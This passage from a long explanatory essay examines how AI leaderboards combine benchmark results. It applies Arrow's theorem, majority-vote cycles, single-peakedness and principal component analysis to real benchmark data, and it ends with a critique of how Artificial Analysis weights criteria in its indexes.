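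| Bradley–Terry rating | Votes between pairs of answers | An estimate of how often voters as a whole prefer one model to another | Which voters share which preferences, and how strongly they hold them |
| Mean win rate | The order of the models on each benchmark | How often a model beats the others in the set | The size of every lead |
| Time horizon | Successes and failures on tasks with known or estimated human times | The human working time at which the model succeeds half of the time | Differences between tasks of the same length, and work outside the task set |

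## What a ranking built from several criteria cannot guarantee

Mean win rate can reverse the order of two models when a third joins the leaderboard. Other ways of combining rankings avoid this fault but have different ones. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method avoids them all. Arrow was thinking of people choosing between policies or candidates, but researchers have since applied his theorem to AI benchmarks, treating the models as candidates and the criteria, such as accuracy and speed, as voters.

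### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that combine rankings of the models on each criterion into one overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for such a rule. The table restates each condition for benchmarks and gives an example of a rule that breaks it.

| Condition | In benchmark terms | A rule that breaks it |
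| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible set of rankings | Majority vote, if used only where it gives a proper ranking |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle | Majority vote on each pair of models |
| Weak Pareto | A model that is ahead of another on every criterion is ahead overall | Alphabetical order |
| Non-dictatorship | No single criterion always settles which of two models is ahead | Ranking by accuracy alone |
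| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each criterion | Mean win rate |

With at least three models and two criteria, no rule meets all five conditions. Each rule in the last column meets the other four, so the conflict arises only when all five are required together.

The theorem shows that any rule that has to work for all possible results will break one of the other four conditions for some results. It doesn't show that every ranking is wrong, or that nobody can sensibly rank a particular set of models.

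### Three models in a circle

Majority voting, the simplest rule, can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports examples in Stanford's HELM results for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. These are the figures for three older models in one subject, Formal Logic.

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Length of output |
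| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 s | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 s | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 s | 1.00 byte |

Three language models can be compared on accuracy, time and output length, with less time and shorter output counting as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, and Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, but GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Whichever of these models a leaderboard puts first, another is ahead of it on two of the three measures. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in elections.

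The circle depends on ignoring the size of each lead. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by 0.08 seconds and about a sixth of a byte (a byte holds one ordinary letter), but its accuracy is 25 percentage points lower. Few users would accept that trade, but a majority vote counts each measure equally, however small the lead.

Gordienko and colleagues found circles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but a subject counted if it had even one. They tried every group of three measures from a list of six and treated near-ties as abstentions. With 22 models, this gave them up to 30,800 combinations of three models and three measures to search in each subject.

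A broader test gives a better idea of how often circles occur. It covered 198,702 cases, each with a set of models, a group of measures and one subject. Majority voting produced a ranking without circles in 93.65% of cases, while random rankings would have done so in 66.64%. Majority voting's success rate was 98.3% with three models and three measures, and fell to 80% with nine models. The test included four slightly different versions of accuracy, which made circles less likely.

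### A reversal near the top of the table

Averaging each model's ranks never produces a circle, because it orders the models by a number, but it breaks the independence condition. Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models with complete results in High School World History by their average rank for accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 (a larger version than the one above) fourth, and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 each moved up a place and Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth.

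Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5. Although neither of those two models' own results changed, including Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus down one place on time and left GPT-3.5's place the same. This worsened Claude 3 Opus's average rank by a third of a place.

Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. The search was narrower than the search for circles because it used only these three measures. But 15 models form 105 pairs, and a reversal in any pair counted, even one between twelfth and thirteenth place.

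Scholars disagree about whether Arrow's independence condition covers candidates who join or leave, since the condition compares different rankings of the same candidates. The distinction doesn't matter for average ranks, because adding a model that comes last on every measure doesn't change the other models' ranks. Adding Llama-2 therefore affects those ranks in the same way as moving it up from last place on some measures, which Arrow's condition covers.

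### One set of results or every possible set

Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to a fixed data set. Without ties, three criteria can rank three models in 216 ways, of which only 12 produce a circle. A rule with an unrestricted domain has to handle all 216. A benchmark with 57 subjects contains at most 57 of them, and perhaps none of the 12 that produce a circle.

The philosopher Susan Hurley raised a related objection about moral criteria, arguing that a criterion, unlike a person, can rank given alternatives in only one way. A test with a fixed answer key likewise ranks a fixed set of models in only one way. The objection is weaker for a leaderboard that has to last, because its publisher chooses a rule before knowing how next year's models will perform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow similarly required a rule to handle many possible rankings because people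 choose the rule before they know everyone's preferences.

A publisher can also avoid the theorem's limits by using scores, which contain more information than ranks. A weighted average with fixed weights always gives a ranking, and a third model cannot affect the order of two others. Artificial Analysis preserves this property by freezing a model's Elo rating when the model is added, so models added later cannot change its index score.

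The publisher has to decide how much one criterion is worth in terms of another. In Formal Logic, GPT-4 is 16 points more accurate than Qwen1.5 but 0.17 seconds slower. If length doesn't count, GPT-4 stays ahead as long as a tenth of a second is worth less than about 9.4 points of accuracy. The economist Amartya Sen showed that using scores avoids an impossibility result only if the scores are comparable between voters. Arrow doubted that anyone could compare the strength of different people's preferences. A benchmark publisher can set an exchange rate between criteria, but can't derive it from the results.

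### Diverse benchmarks and unstable rankings

Averages of scores have their own stability problem, which Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They defined a benchmark's diversity as how much the order of the models differs between its tasks. Diversity is 0 if the order is the same on every task and close to 1 if the orders look random. They defined sensitivity as how far the overall ranking can change when someone alters the benchmark without changing the order of the existing models on any task.

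For benchmarks that average scores, the alteration replaced part of a task's answer key with random answers. This moves every model's score toward the guessing level by the same proportion. If 80% of the key remains, a 10-point lead shrinks to 8 points. A computer searched for the combination of changes that changed the ranking most. For benchmarks that use win rates, it searched for lower-ranked models whose inclusion would reorder the top fifth.

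Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse benchmarks were generally more sensitive. Across seven benchmarks that average scores, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with one measure of sensitivity, the share of pairs that swapped, and 0.77 with another, the largest move of any one model. Across eleven win-rate benchmarks, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. Of the three score-averaging benchmarks in the table, OpenLLM mixes mathematics, science and common-sense questions, while the tasks in GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older tests of language understanding, are more alike.

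| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that swapped | Largest move, as a share of the maximum possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

When a ranking uses average scores, the changes Zhang and Hardt call irrelevant are equivalent to changing the tasks' weights. Shrinking every score gap between models on a task to 80% affects the ranking exactly as cutting the task's weight to 80% would. The search could cut a weight to 1% or less, which no sensible publisher would do by accident. In a milder version, at least half of each answer key had to remain, so one task's weight could at most double relative to another's. Even then, 13% of OpenLLM's model pairs swapped order, and one model's rank moved by 45% of the maximum possible.

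The paper's title calls the trade-off inherent, which can be proved at one extreme. If all tasks rank the models in the same order, no set of positive weights can change that order. How quickly the ranking becomes unstable as the tasks begin to disagree has to be measured, and the evidence here comes from 18 benchmarks.

Publishers sometimes drop tasks altogether to save money. BIG-bench Lite, for example, keeps 24 of more than 200. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a well-chosen subset can approximately preserve the share of tasks on which each model ranks within each cutoff, such as the top ten. The number of tasks needed depends on the permitted error and grows slowly with the number of models, but it does not depend on the size of the full benchmark.

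### When majority voting works

Majority voting meets the independence condition, so it is attractive wherever circles cannot occur. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black identified one such case, in which the rankings are single-peaked. This means we can arrange the models in a single line, the same for every criterion, so that results on each criterion get steadily worse in both directions from that criterion's best model.

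Gordienko and colleagues give an example from the subject Human Aging.

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Length of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-1106 | 85.7% | 0.472 s | 1.027 bytes |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 s | 1.000 byte |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 s | 1.013 bytes |

The models are already in a suitable order. Accuracy worsens from top to bottom, time worsens from bottom to top, and length is best in the middle. GPT-4-0613 beats each of the others on two of the three measures, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4-1106 on time and length, so the pairwise comparisons don't form a circle.

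With three models, the rankings are single-peaked whenever at least one model is never last. GPT-4-0613 meets this condition, but in Formal Logic each model came last on one measure. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that Condorcet's original example is likewise not single-peaked in any order.

Black's result holds for any odd number of criteria without ties, and the reason is fairly simple.

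1. Put the models in the line and mark the best model on each criterion. Call the model at the median mark M.
2. Compare M with any model to its left. M is ahead on every criterion whose mark is at M or to its right, and these are more than half of the criteria. The same argument works for models to the right, so M beats every other model.
3. Remove M. The remaining models are still single-peaked in the same line, so the argument gives second place, then third, and so on.

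Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 groups of measures, for a total of 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of them, about 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. Their published percentages imply that 451 of these 1,426 settings used four or six measures. Black's theorem needs an odd number of measures, so it guarantees a proper ranking in only the other 975.

The choice of measures also matters a great deal. The next table covers groups of three, where "efficiency" means time or length.

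| Measures | Single-peaked | Majority vote gives a proper ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three versions of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two versions of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One version of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The second row looks better than it is because two of its three measures are versions of accuracy. These nearly always agree and so override the third, making the result close to a ranking by accuracy alone. The last row is a fairer test of criteria that conflict.

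Single-peakedness also becomes rarer as the number of models grows. With three measures, rankings were single-peaked in 92.6% of cases with three models but only 22.6% with nine, and many leaderboards list dozens of models. Breaking ties at random instead of alphabetically reduced the share of settings that were single-peaked in every subject from 41% to about 30%.

Single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary for majority voting to give a proper ranking. In OpenML, a collection of data sets for testing simpler machine-learning methods, none of 80 data sets was single-peaked, but majority voting still gave a proper ranking in 40. In another 21, one method beat every other even though the full ranking contained a circle. Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking for circles directly. If there is one, a publisher can still name a model that beats all the others or, failing that, the smallest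 group whose members all beat every model outside it.

A proper ranking can still depend on trivial differences. In Human Aging, GPT-4-0613 beats GPT-3.5 by two measures to one only because of a lead of about a hundredth of a byte. A publisher who wants one table for all of MMLU also has to combine the 57 subject rankings, and Black's theorem doesn't cover that step if those rankings differ.

### Users who want different things

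People are also voters with different priorities, and no single quality score represents them all. The earlier six-model example compared a divided population with a varied one. In both, for every pair of models, 60% of users preferred the alphabetically earlier one. Any rule that counts users equally and meets Arrow's independence condition must therefore give both populations the same ranking. Telling the populations apart requires information that the condition excludes, so someone who wants a leaderboard to represent large minorities has a reason to drop that condition.

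The problem also appeared when Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users from LMArena votes. They ranked 20 leading models separately for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, using the Bradley–Terry method. Each simulated user belonged to one category and had preferences close to its ranking. When users varied little within each category, the top four models in the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed because more than a quarter of users preferred the same excluded model to all four. The top five also failed a similar test, where the limit was one fifth.

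The excluded model was probably an early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It ranked first in two categories that together made up 30% of the simulated users, but sixth overall. The new methods ranked it second or third, and their rankings stayed within the limits at every cutoff.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For a chosen group of k models, it limits the share of dissatisfied users to slightly more than 16/k, which is over 100% for any group of 16 or fewer. The case for using the method on a short list therefore depends on the simulations, which assumed that each user has consistent preferences, although the same person may want different models for different prompts.

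### How Arrow's theorem differs from the map theorem

Both theorems rule out a perfect result, but the map theorem is about a particular object, while Arrow's theorem is about a rule that has to work for every possible set of rankings. The globe is curved everywhere, so no flat map of any part of it can keep all distances. A closer geometric equivalent of Arrow's theorem would be that no method can flatten every surface without stretching it. Some curved surfaces, such as the label on a can, can still be flattened without stretching. Single-peaked rankings are a similar exception, because their structure avoids the conflict in Arrow's theorem.

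Maps and rankings also differ in the smallest cases. Even a map of one village has a tiny error, while a majority vote between two models meets all of Arrow's conditions. More information can also help with rankings, since scores and an agreed exchange rate between criteria remove the circle in Formal Logic, but more surveying cannot remove the distortion from a flat map.

Arrow's theorem therefore does not show that every AI ranking must contain a cycle or an unstable comparison. A publisher has to check the actual results to see whether a particular ranking has either problem.

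## How much of the results a single dimension keeps

A ranking can place A above B, B above C, and C above A only if its criteria put them in different orders. AI benchmarks mostly rank models in similar orders, and a model that does well at mathematics usually does well at programming too. This is the best defense of a single score, because one number can replace many with little loss if they rise and fall together.

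Epoch AI measured how similarly 15 benchmarks rank models, and sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Rankings on a mathematics test therefore predict rankings on a coding test only somewhat less well than they predict rankings on another mathematics test.

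### Two benchmarks reduced to one number

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that keeps as much as possible of the differences between models. We can show how it works with two benchmarks whose scores have correlation r. If we rescale both sets of scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, the total variance is 2.

1. Add each model's two scores and divide by √2. The result has a variance of 1 + r.
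2. Subtract one score from the other and divide by √2. The result has a variance of 1 − r, so the two variances still total 2.
3. If r is positive, the sum has the larger variance and is the first principal component. Its share of the total is (1 + r)/2.

When two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.68, the first principal component accounts for 84% of their variance. It would still account for 50% if they were uncorrelated, so the percentage means little unless the reader knows how many benchmarks were included. For p benchmarks that all correlate equally at r, the share is (1 + (p − 1)r)/p, which is about 8% for twelve uncorrelated benchmarks.

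Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, prove a closely related result. If two benchmarks have correlation r, their equal-weight average has a correlation of √((1 + r)/2) with each of them, and no other positive weights give a higher correlation with both. At r = 0.68 this is 0.92, so the average is a good substitute for either benchmark. But if r is negative, the difference between the scores becomes the first component. A large first component is therefore a sign of general ability only if all the benchmarks have positive weights in it.

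Factor analysis splits each benchmark score into a part shared with the other benchmarks and a part unique to that benchmark, which includes measurement error. If both benchmarks depend equally on one factor, that factor accounts for a share r of the variance in each, or 68% in this example. The principal component accounts for more, 84%, because it also absorbs some of the unique variance, so percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

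Even when benchmark scores are unrelated, one component will be larger than the others by chance, especially when there are few models. Researchers therefore often run a parallel analysis, in which they generate random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks and keep only the components of the real results that are larger than those the random scores usually produce.

### The case for one dimension

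*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence for a single dimension. It studied the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of July 6. The main analysis used 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, counting one model under two reasoning settings as two configurations. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. That is equal to the combined variance of 9.5 benchmarks, compared with a chance level of about 1.8. The second component was well below its own chance level.

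*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models on ten benchmarks, with a single factor accounting for 75% of the total variance. Those scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so the result is not fully independent confirmation.

A more practical test is to hide some scores and try to predict them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the table's cells filled. Predictions worked best with two dimensions. Scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. That is accurate enough to tell a leading model from a weak one, but half of the errors were larger, and GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by only about seven points on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

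In the parts of this table without gaps, the first component accounted for between 78% and 90% of the variance, and the first two together always accounted for more than 90%. These percentages are weaker evidence than the predictions because the complete parts are small. The part with the most benchmarks has 13 but covers only six models, and five components can reproduce any six models' scores exactly.

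### "Claudiness"

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found a much smaller first component, which explains only about half of the variance in the data behind its own Epoch Capabilities Index. The component's weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it still looks like general ability. Half is also within the 40–60% range that Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives as typical for tests of human cognitive ability.

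No single percentage describes AI benchmarks in general, and the difference from Zhu's 79.4% probably comes partly from the data. Artificial Analysis runs every benchmark itself, in the same way, and Zhu used only models with complete results. Epoch AI's collection includes tests of vision and computer use, and its missing scores had to be estimated from those of similar models.

Epoch AI also found a second component, which was borderline in the parallel analysis. It gives positive weights to several benchmarks in which a model acts as an agent, such as OSWorld, where it operates a computer, and negative weights to two vision benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five models highest on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

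A borderline component could be due to chance, but later results make that less likely. Four of the five models at one end of Zeng and Papailiopoulos' second dimension are also Claude models. Coding and long documents are at the same end, and competition mathematics and web search are at the other. This matches Epoch AI's finding on mathematics but not its broader finding on agents, since web search is also agent work.

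Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared each Claude model's general index value with separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics. Most generations, including recent ones, did better at software engineering than their general values would suggest. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general values in that subject.

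A second dimension that accounts for little of the variance among all models can still matter a great deal to someone choosing between a Claude model and an OpenAI model, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are at opposite ends of that dimension.

### Predicting a hidden benchmark

Zhu tested directly whether more dimensions are useful. The study tried to predict scores on each of four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work or tasks that use software tools, from scores on the other eleven benchmarks. One set of predictions used only the average of the eleven scores, and another used three factors extracted from them. Zhu checked both sets on models that were not used to fit them.

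With ridge regression, a linear method that discourages extreme weights, the average explained 77% of the variance in the economic scores and the three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), where a benchmark's total variance is 1. So a single average misses some real structure. But the reduction was slightly larger on the eight other benchmarks, at 0.048 on average, so this isn't evidence of a separate ability to do economically useful work.

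The result reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees. With three factors instead of the average, the error rose by 0.23 for one such method and 0.18 for another. The linear result deserves more trust, because the tree methods were less accurate than ridge regression when given only the average, and 96 configurations are few for fitting them. But Zhu's analysis plan, written before the data were collected, did not specify which method would count, so the advantage of several factors is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

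This gain is consistent with the single component in the parallel analysis. With 96 configurations, a second dimension has to be fairly large to stand out from chance, but a smaller one can still improve predictions a little.

### More than 4,000 open models

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined individual answers as well as benchmark totals for more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures behind the answers. In the table, misfit measures how far the correlations a structure implies are from the actual ones, so lower is better. Prediction is the chance that, given one correct and one wrong answer it has not seen, the structure rates the correct one as more likely to be correct. Guessing would give 0.5.

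| Structure | Assumption | Misfit | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent factors | Each benchmark has its own ability, unrelated to the others | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | One ability lies behind every question | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | Each benchmark has its own ability, which partly depends on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Each benchmark has its own ability, and these may be related in any pattern | 0.05 | 0.73 |
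| General and specific factors | A general ability, plus an unrelated extra one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General and correlated specific factors | The same, but the extra abilities may be related | 0.04 | 0.77 |

One general factor predicts fairly well, scoring 0.90, but adding a specific factor for each benchmark raises the score to 0.95. Hardy and colleagues prefer this combined model. Allowing the specific factors to be related fits the correlations slightly better but predicts unseen answers much worse, a typical sign of overfitting.

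All six structures, including the preferred one, left some relationships between questions unexplained. The more flexible structures could also fit well even after Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks. A benchmark's name is therefore only a rough guide to what its questions have in common beyond general ability.

A separate analysis divided the variation in benchmark scores by source. The choice of benchmark accounted for 43% of it, mainly because some benchmarks are harder than others, which doesn't show which model is better. The model's submitter accounted for about 9%, more than its architecture (4%) and type of tuning (2%) combined. The submitter's share is about 15% of the variation that remains after excluding benchmark difficulty.

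A submitter's identity stands in for many things the leaderboard did not record, such as training data, computing power and tuning methods. These can make a model better, so this 9% is not simply error, but it would still mislead anyone who used the leaderboard to compare architectures. Another 15% of the total variation was not explained by benchmark, submitter, architecture, tuning or any combination of up to three of them.

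Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by the general factor alone, with adjustments for size, tuning and submitter. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed there. Some of this reshuffling is expected, because the leaderboard's average includes strengths on particular benchmarks and the general factor does not. The result shows that a dominant dimension can sort models into broad groups without determining which is best, not that the other models were in the top 1% by mistake.

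Sha and Zhao found the same instability on this leaderboard using a different method. The leaderboard's first component accounts for about 76% of the variance across 4,576 models, yet drawing the six benchmarks' weights at random changed the leader in 38% of trials. Even when the weights stayed close to equal, the leader changed in 12%.

### Models released years apart

Many of these correlations come from samples that span several years, which makes benchmarks correlate more strongly than they would among models of the same age. Suppose two abilities are unrelated, but scores on both rise by 20 points a year. Among models released on the same day, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of about 10 points. The two benchmarks would then have a correlation of 0.75 in a sample covering three years of evenly spaced releases, but only 0.08 in a sample covering six months.

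Epoch AI's data include both wide and narrow samples of models. The data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* adds that the time horizons and FrontierMath show high correlations partly because they cover a wide range of models, even though current models differ on FrontierMath.

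Researchers can correct for this by estimating how much each score depends on a model's release date and analyzing only what is left. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a study of 19 reasoning tasks, uses model size instead of release date.

| Study | Adjustment | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
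| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |

In every case the general dimension shrinks but does not disappear, though the size of the change is uncertain. Krakauer had only 19 models with complete results. Zhu's estimate of the drop, 14.9 percentage points, has an interval from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are consistent with date adjustment making no difference. Two alternative versions of Zhu's analysis gave drops of 16.5 and 24.1 points.

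Krakauer also reports that the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, but the 0.82 seems to come from a different set of eight benchmarks. On the five benchmarks in the adjusted analysis, a first component that explains 90% of the variance implies an average correlation of about 0.87, so the real drop was probably larger than reported.

Technical choices can matter as much as the adjustment. Kearns first found one dominant factor, which tracked model size and accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Rescaling the scores with a logistic formula, without using any information about size, split that factor into two that accounted for 41% and 37%. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling instead raised the first factor's share to 91.8%.

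Adjusting for the date removes real progress along with the inflation, since newer models are usually better. Whether to adjust depends on the comparison. An index captures the shared upward trend well, which is useful for asking how far AI has come since 2023. But the trend doesn't help someone choose between two models released this autumn, so for that choice the adjusted figures are the better guide to how much of the results a single score keeps.

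The choice of models can even change a correlation's sign. Sha and Zhao report a correlation of about +0.5 between MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, across 4,576 models. Among 188 selected models, many of them well known, the correlation was −0.64. In that smaller group, no weighted average of the two scores could have a correlation above 0.42 with both. Differences in model size between the two samples explain part of the reversal, but the correlation within the smaller group remains negative after adjusting for model size.

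Krakauer's title refers to a possible decline in the general factor. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for models released from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. But the later group has only four models, and unrelated scores for four models on four tests would typically produce a share of about 60%. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

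### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI's article on Claudiness suggests two reasons why one dimension might dominate. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

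Psychologists have had a similar argument since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated and proposed general intelligence as the cause. Krakauer distinguishes this causal claim from the correlation itself, which could also have other explanations, such as each test drawing on many small abilities and any two tests sharing some of them. A first component that explains 79% of the variance is compatible with any of these explanations.

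If the deep explanation is right, a high index value is good evidence that a model will also do well on kinds of tasks that no benchmark covers. If the contingent one is right, it is good evidence only when developers have trained for those kinds of tasks. Studies of existing benchmarks can't settle which explanation is right. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that an ability doesn't show up in the scores if no benchmark tests it or if the models hardly differ in it.

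Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, since they would need less of it if every improvement carried over to everything else. But they might be buying this data even if training on it also improves other abilities.

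Hardy and colleagues' results also fit the contingent explanation. Open models set up to follow instructions in a chat format did better on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark and worse on the factor specific to MuSR, though the MuSR effect was much less consistent. The results compare existing models, so other differences in training could be responsible.

Krakauer looked for specialized abilities by removing the first component and examining the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24, which Krakauer takes as evidence of distinct groups of abilities beneath the general factor. But the negative average is mostly a result of arithmetic. When the first component gives five benchmarks nearly equal weights, removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to almost zero, which forces the average correlation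 to about −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. Mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, at 0.59, as did school arithmetic and programming, at 0.53. But the correlation between mathematics and science was 0.92 among models from one period and 0.13 among models from the next, so at least that grouping seems to depend on which models were on the market.

Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data, then checking whether the results follow the general dimension. A strong correlation would favor the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't tell what is unusual. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which could make the abilities people hear about seem less general than most. A developer could run a more direct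 experiment by training each copy of a model on a different skill and measuring how much it improves at the others.

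## Where a single score misrepresents a particular model

A single score can summarize thousands of models well and still badly misrepresent one of them. On a map, Tissot's ellipse shows the distortion at each place, so a reader can check how distorted Norway is. AI indexes have no standard equivalent for individual models. Simple calculations can provide some of this information, although the comparison to maps is only an illustration.

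### Tissot's ellipse beyond maps

Researchers have used ellipses like Tissot's on other kinds of pictures. Biologists often measure more than a thousand genes in each cell, then use a program such as UMAP to draw the cells as points on a flat plot, with similar cells close together. Like a map projection, this stretches some distances and shrinks others. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026) presents software that estimates this distortion around each point and draws it as an ellipse, which the researchers describe as a generalization of Tissot's indicatrix.

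They first tried it on invented data, with 500 points scattered around one center and another 500 scattered ten times more tightly around a second. UMAP drew both groups at about the same size. The ellipses were smaller on the widely scattered group, correctly showing that a centimeter there stood for a larger difference in the data. On a plot of 2,683 blood cells, the ellipses for two types of immune cell mostly pointed in different directions, so the direction of greatest stretching depended on the cell type.

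The comparison with maps is older than this software. *A Review, Framework and R toolkit for Exploring, Evaluating, and Comparing Visualizations* (2019) likened its diagnostic pictures to Tissot's indicatrix, and *Geometric Autoencoders* (2023) drew indicatrices on flat plots made by a neural network.

The closest use on AI models themselves is in *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* (Cao and Mai, 2026). A location encoder is a neural network that turns a latitude and longitude into a long list of numbers, which other programs use to predict things such as which species live there. For each place, Cao and Mai compared the network's outputs at points the same distance away in 32 directions and fitted an ellipse to the differences. This required no knowledge of the network's internal workings.

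They tested 13 published versions of such networks. Within 1 km of each of 20 sites, they compared the 40 places nearest on the ground with the 40 whose outputs were most similar. The typical overlap was between 57.5% and 87.5%, depending on the version. In 265 of 299 comparisons, the fitted ellipse alone identified exactly the 40 places with the most similar outputs, so a good local measure can predict particular errors.

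This works because the network's input has only two directions, north–south and east–west. A small circle on the ground becomes an ellipse however many numbers the network outputs. An index, by contrast, turns many numbers into one. All the profiles close to a given model's profile end up on a short stretch of a line, so there is no ellipse to draw. There is also no natural circle to start from, because while a kilometer north is as long as a kilometer east, nobody can say whether a point on a coding test equals a point on a legal one.

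### Rates of exchange

The weights in an index determine how much a gain in one ability makes up for a loss in another. In the current Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, the office projects in AA-Briefcase have three times the weight of avoiding false answers, which is measured as 100% minus the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. A 5-point rise on AA-Briefcase therefore cancels a 15-point fall in avoiding false answers.

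For Claude Fable 5.1, a 15-point rise in the hallucination rate would mean about 148 more wrong answers in 3,000. Someone who used the model to look up facts would notice the extra errors, but they would not show in the index if the model had improved enough at office work.

The company also publishes indexes for particular professions, which reuse most of the same tests with different weights. The table shows the exchange rate in each index, calculated from the weights in Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*.

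| Index | Weight of avoiding false answers | Weight of AA-Briefcase | Briefcase gain that cancels a 15-point fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence Index | 5% | 15% | 5 points |
| Strategy & Ops | 5% | 30% | 2.5 points |
| Healthcare & Medical | 10% | 25% | 6 points |
| Finance & Accounting | 15% | 30% | 7.5 points |
| Legal | 15% | 25% | 9 points |
| Engineering | 0% | 15% | None needed |
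| Economics | 0% | 30% | None needed |

Artificial Analysis bases these weights on how often each ability appears in real tasks in the field. That is a reasonable start, but frequency is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake does. I expect an invented statistic to harm an economist about as much as it harms an accountant, yet only the accountant's index directly penalizes it.

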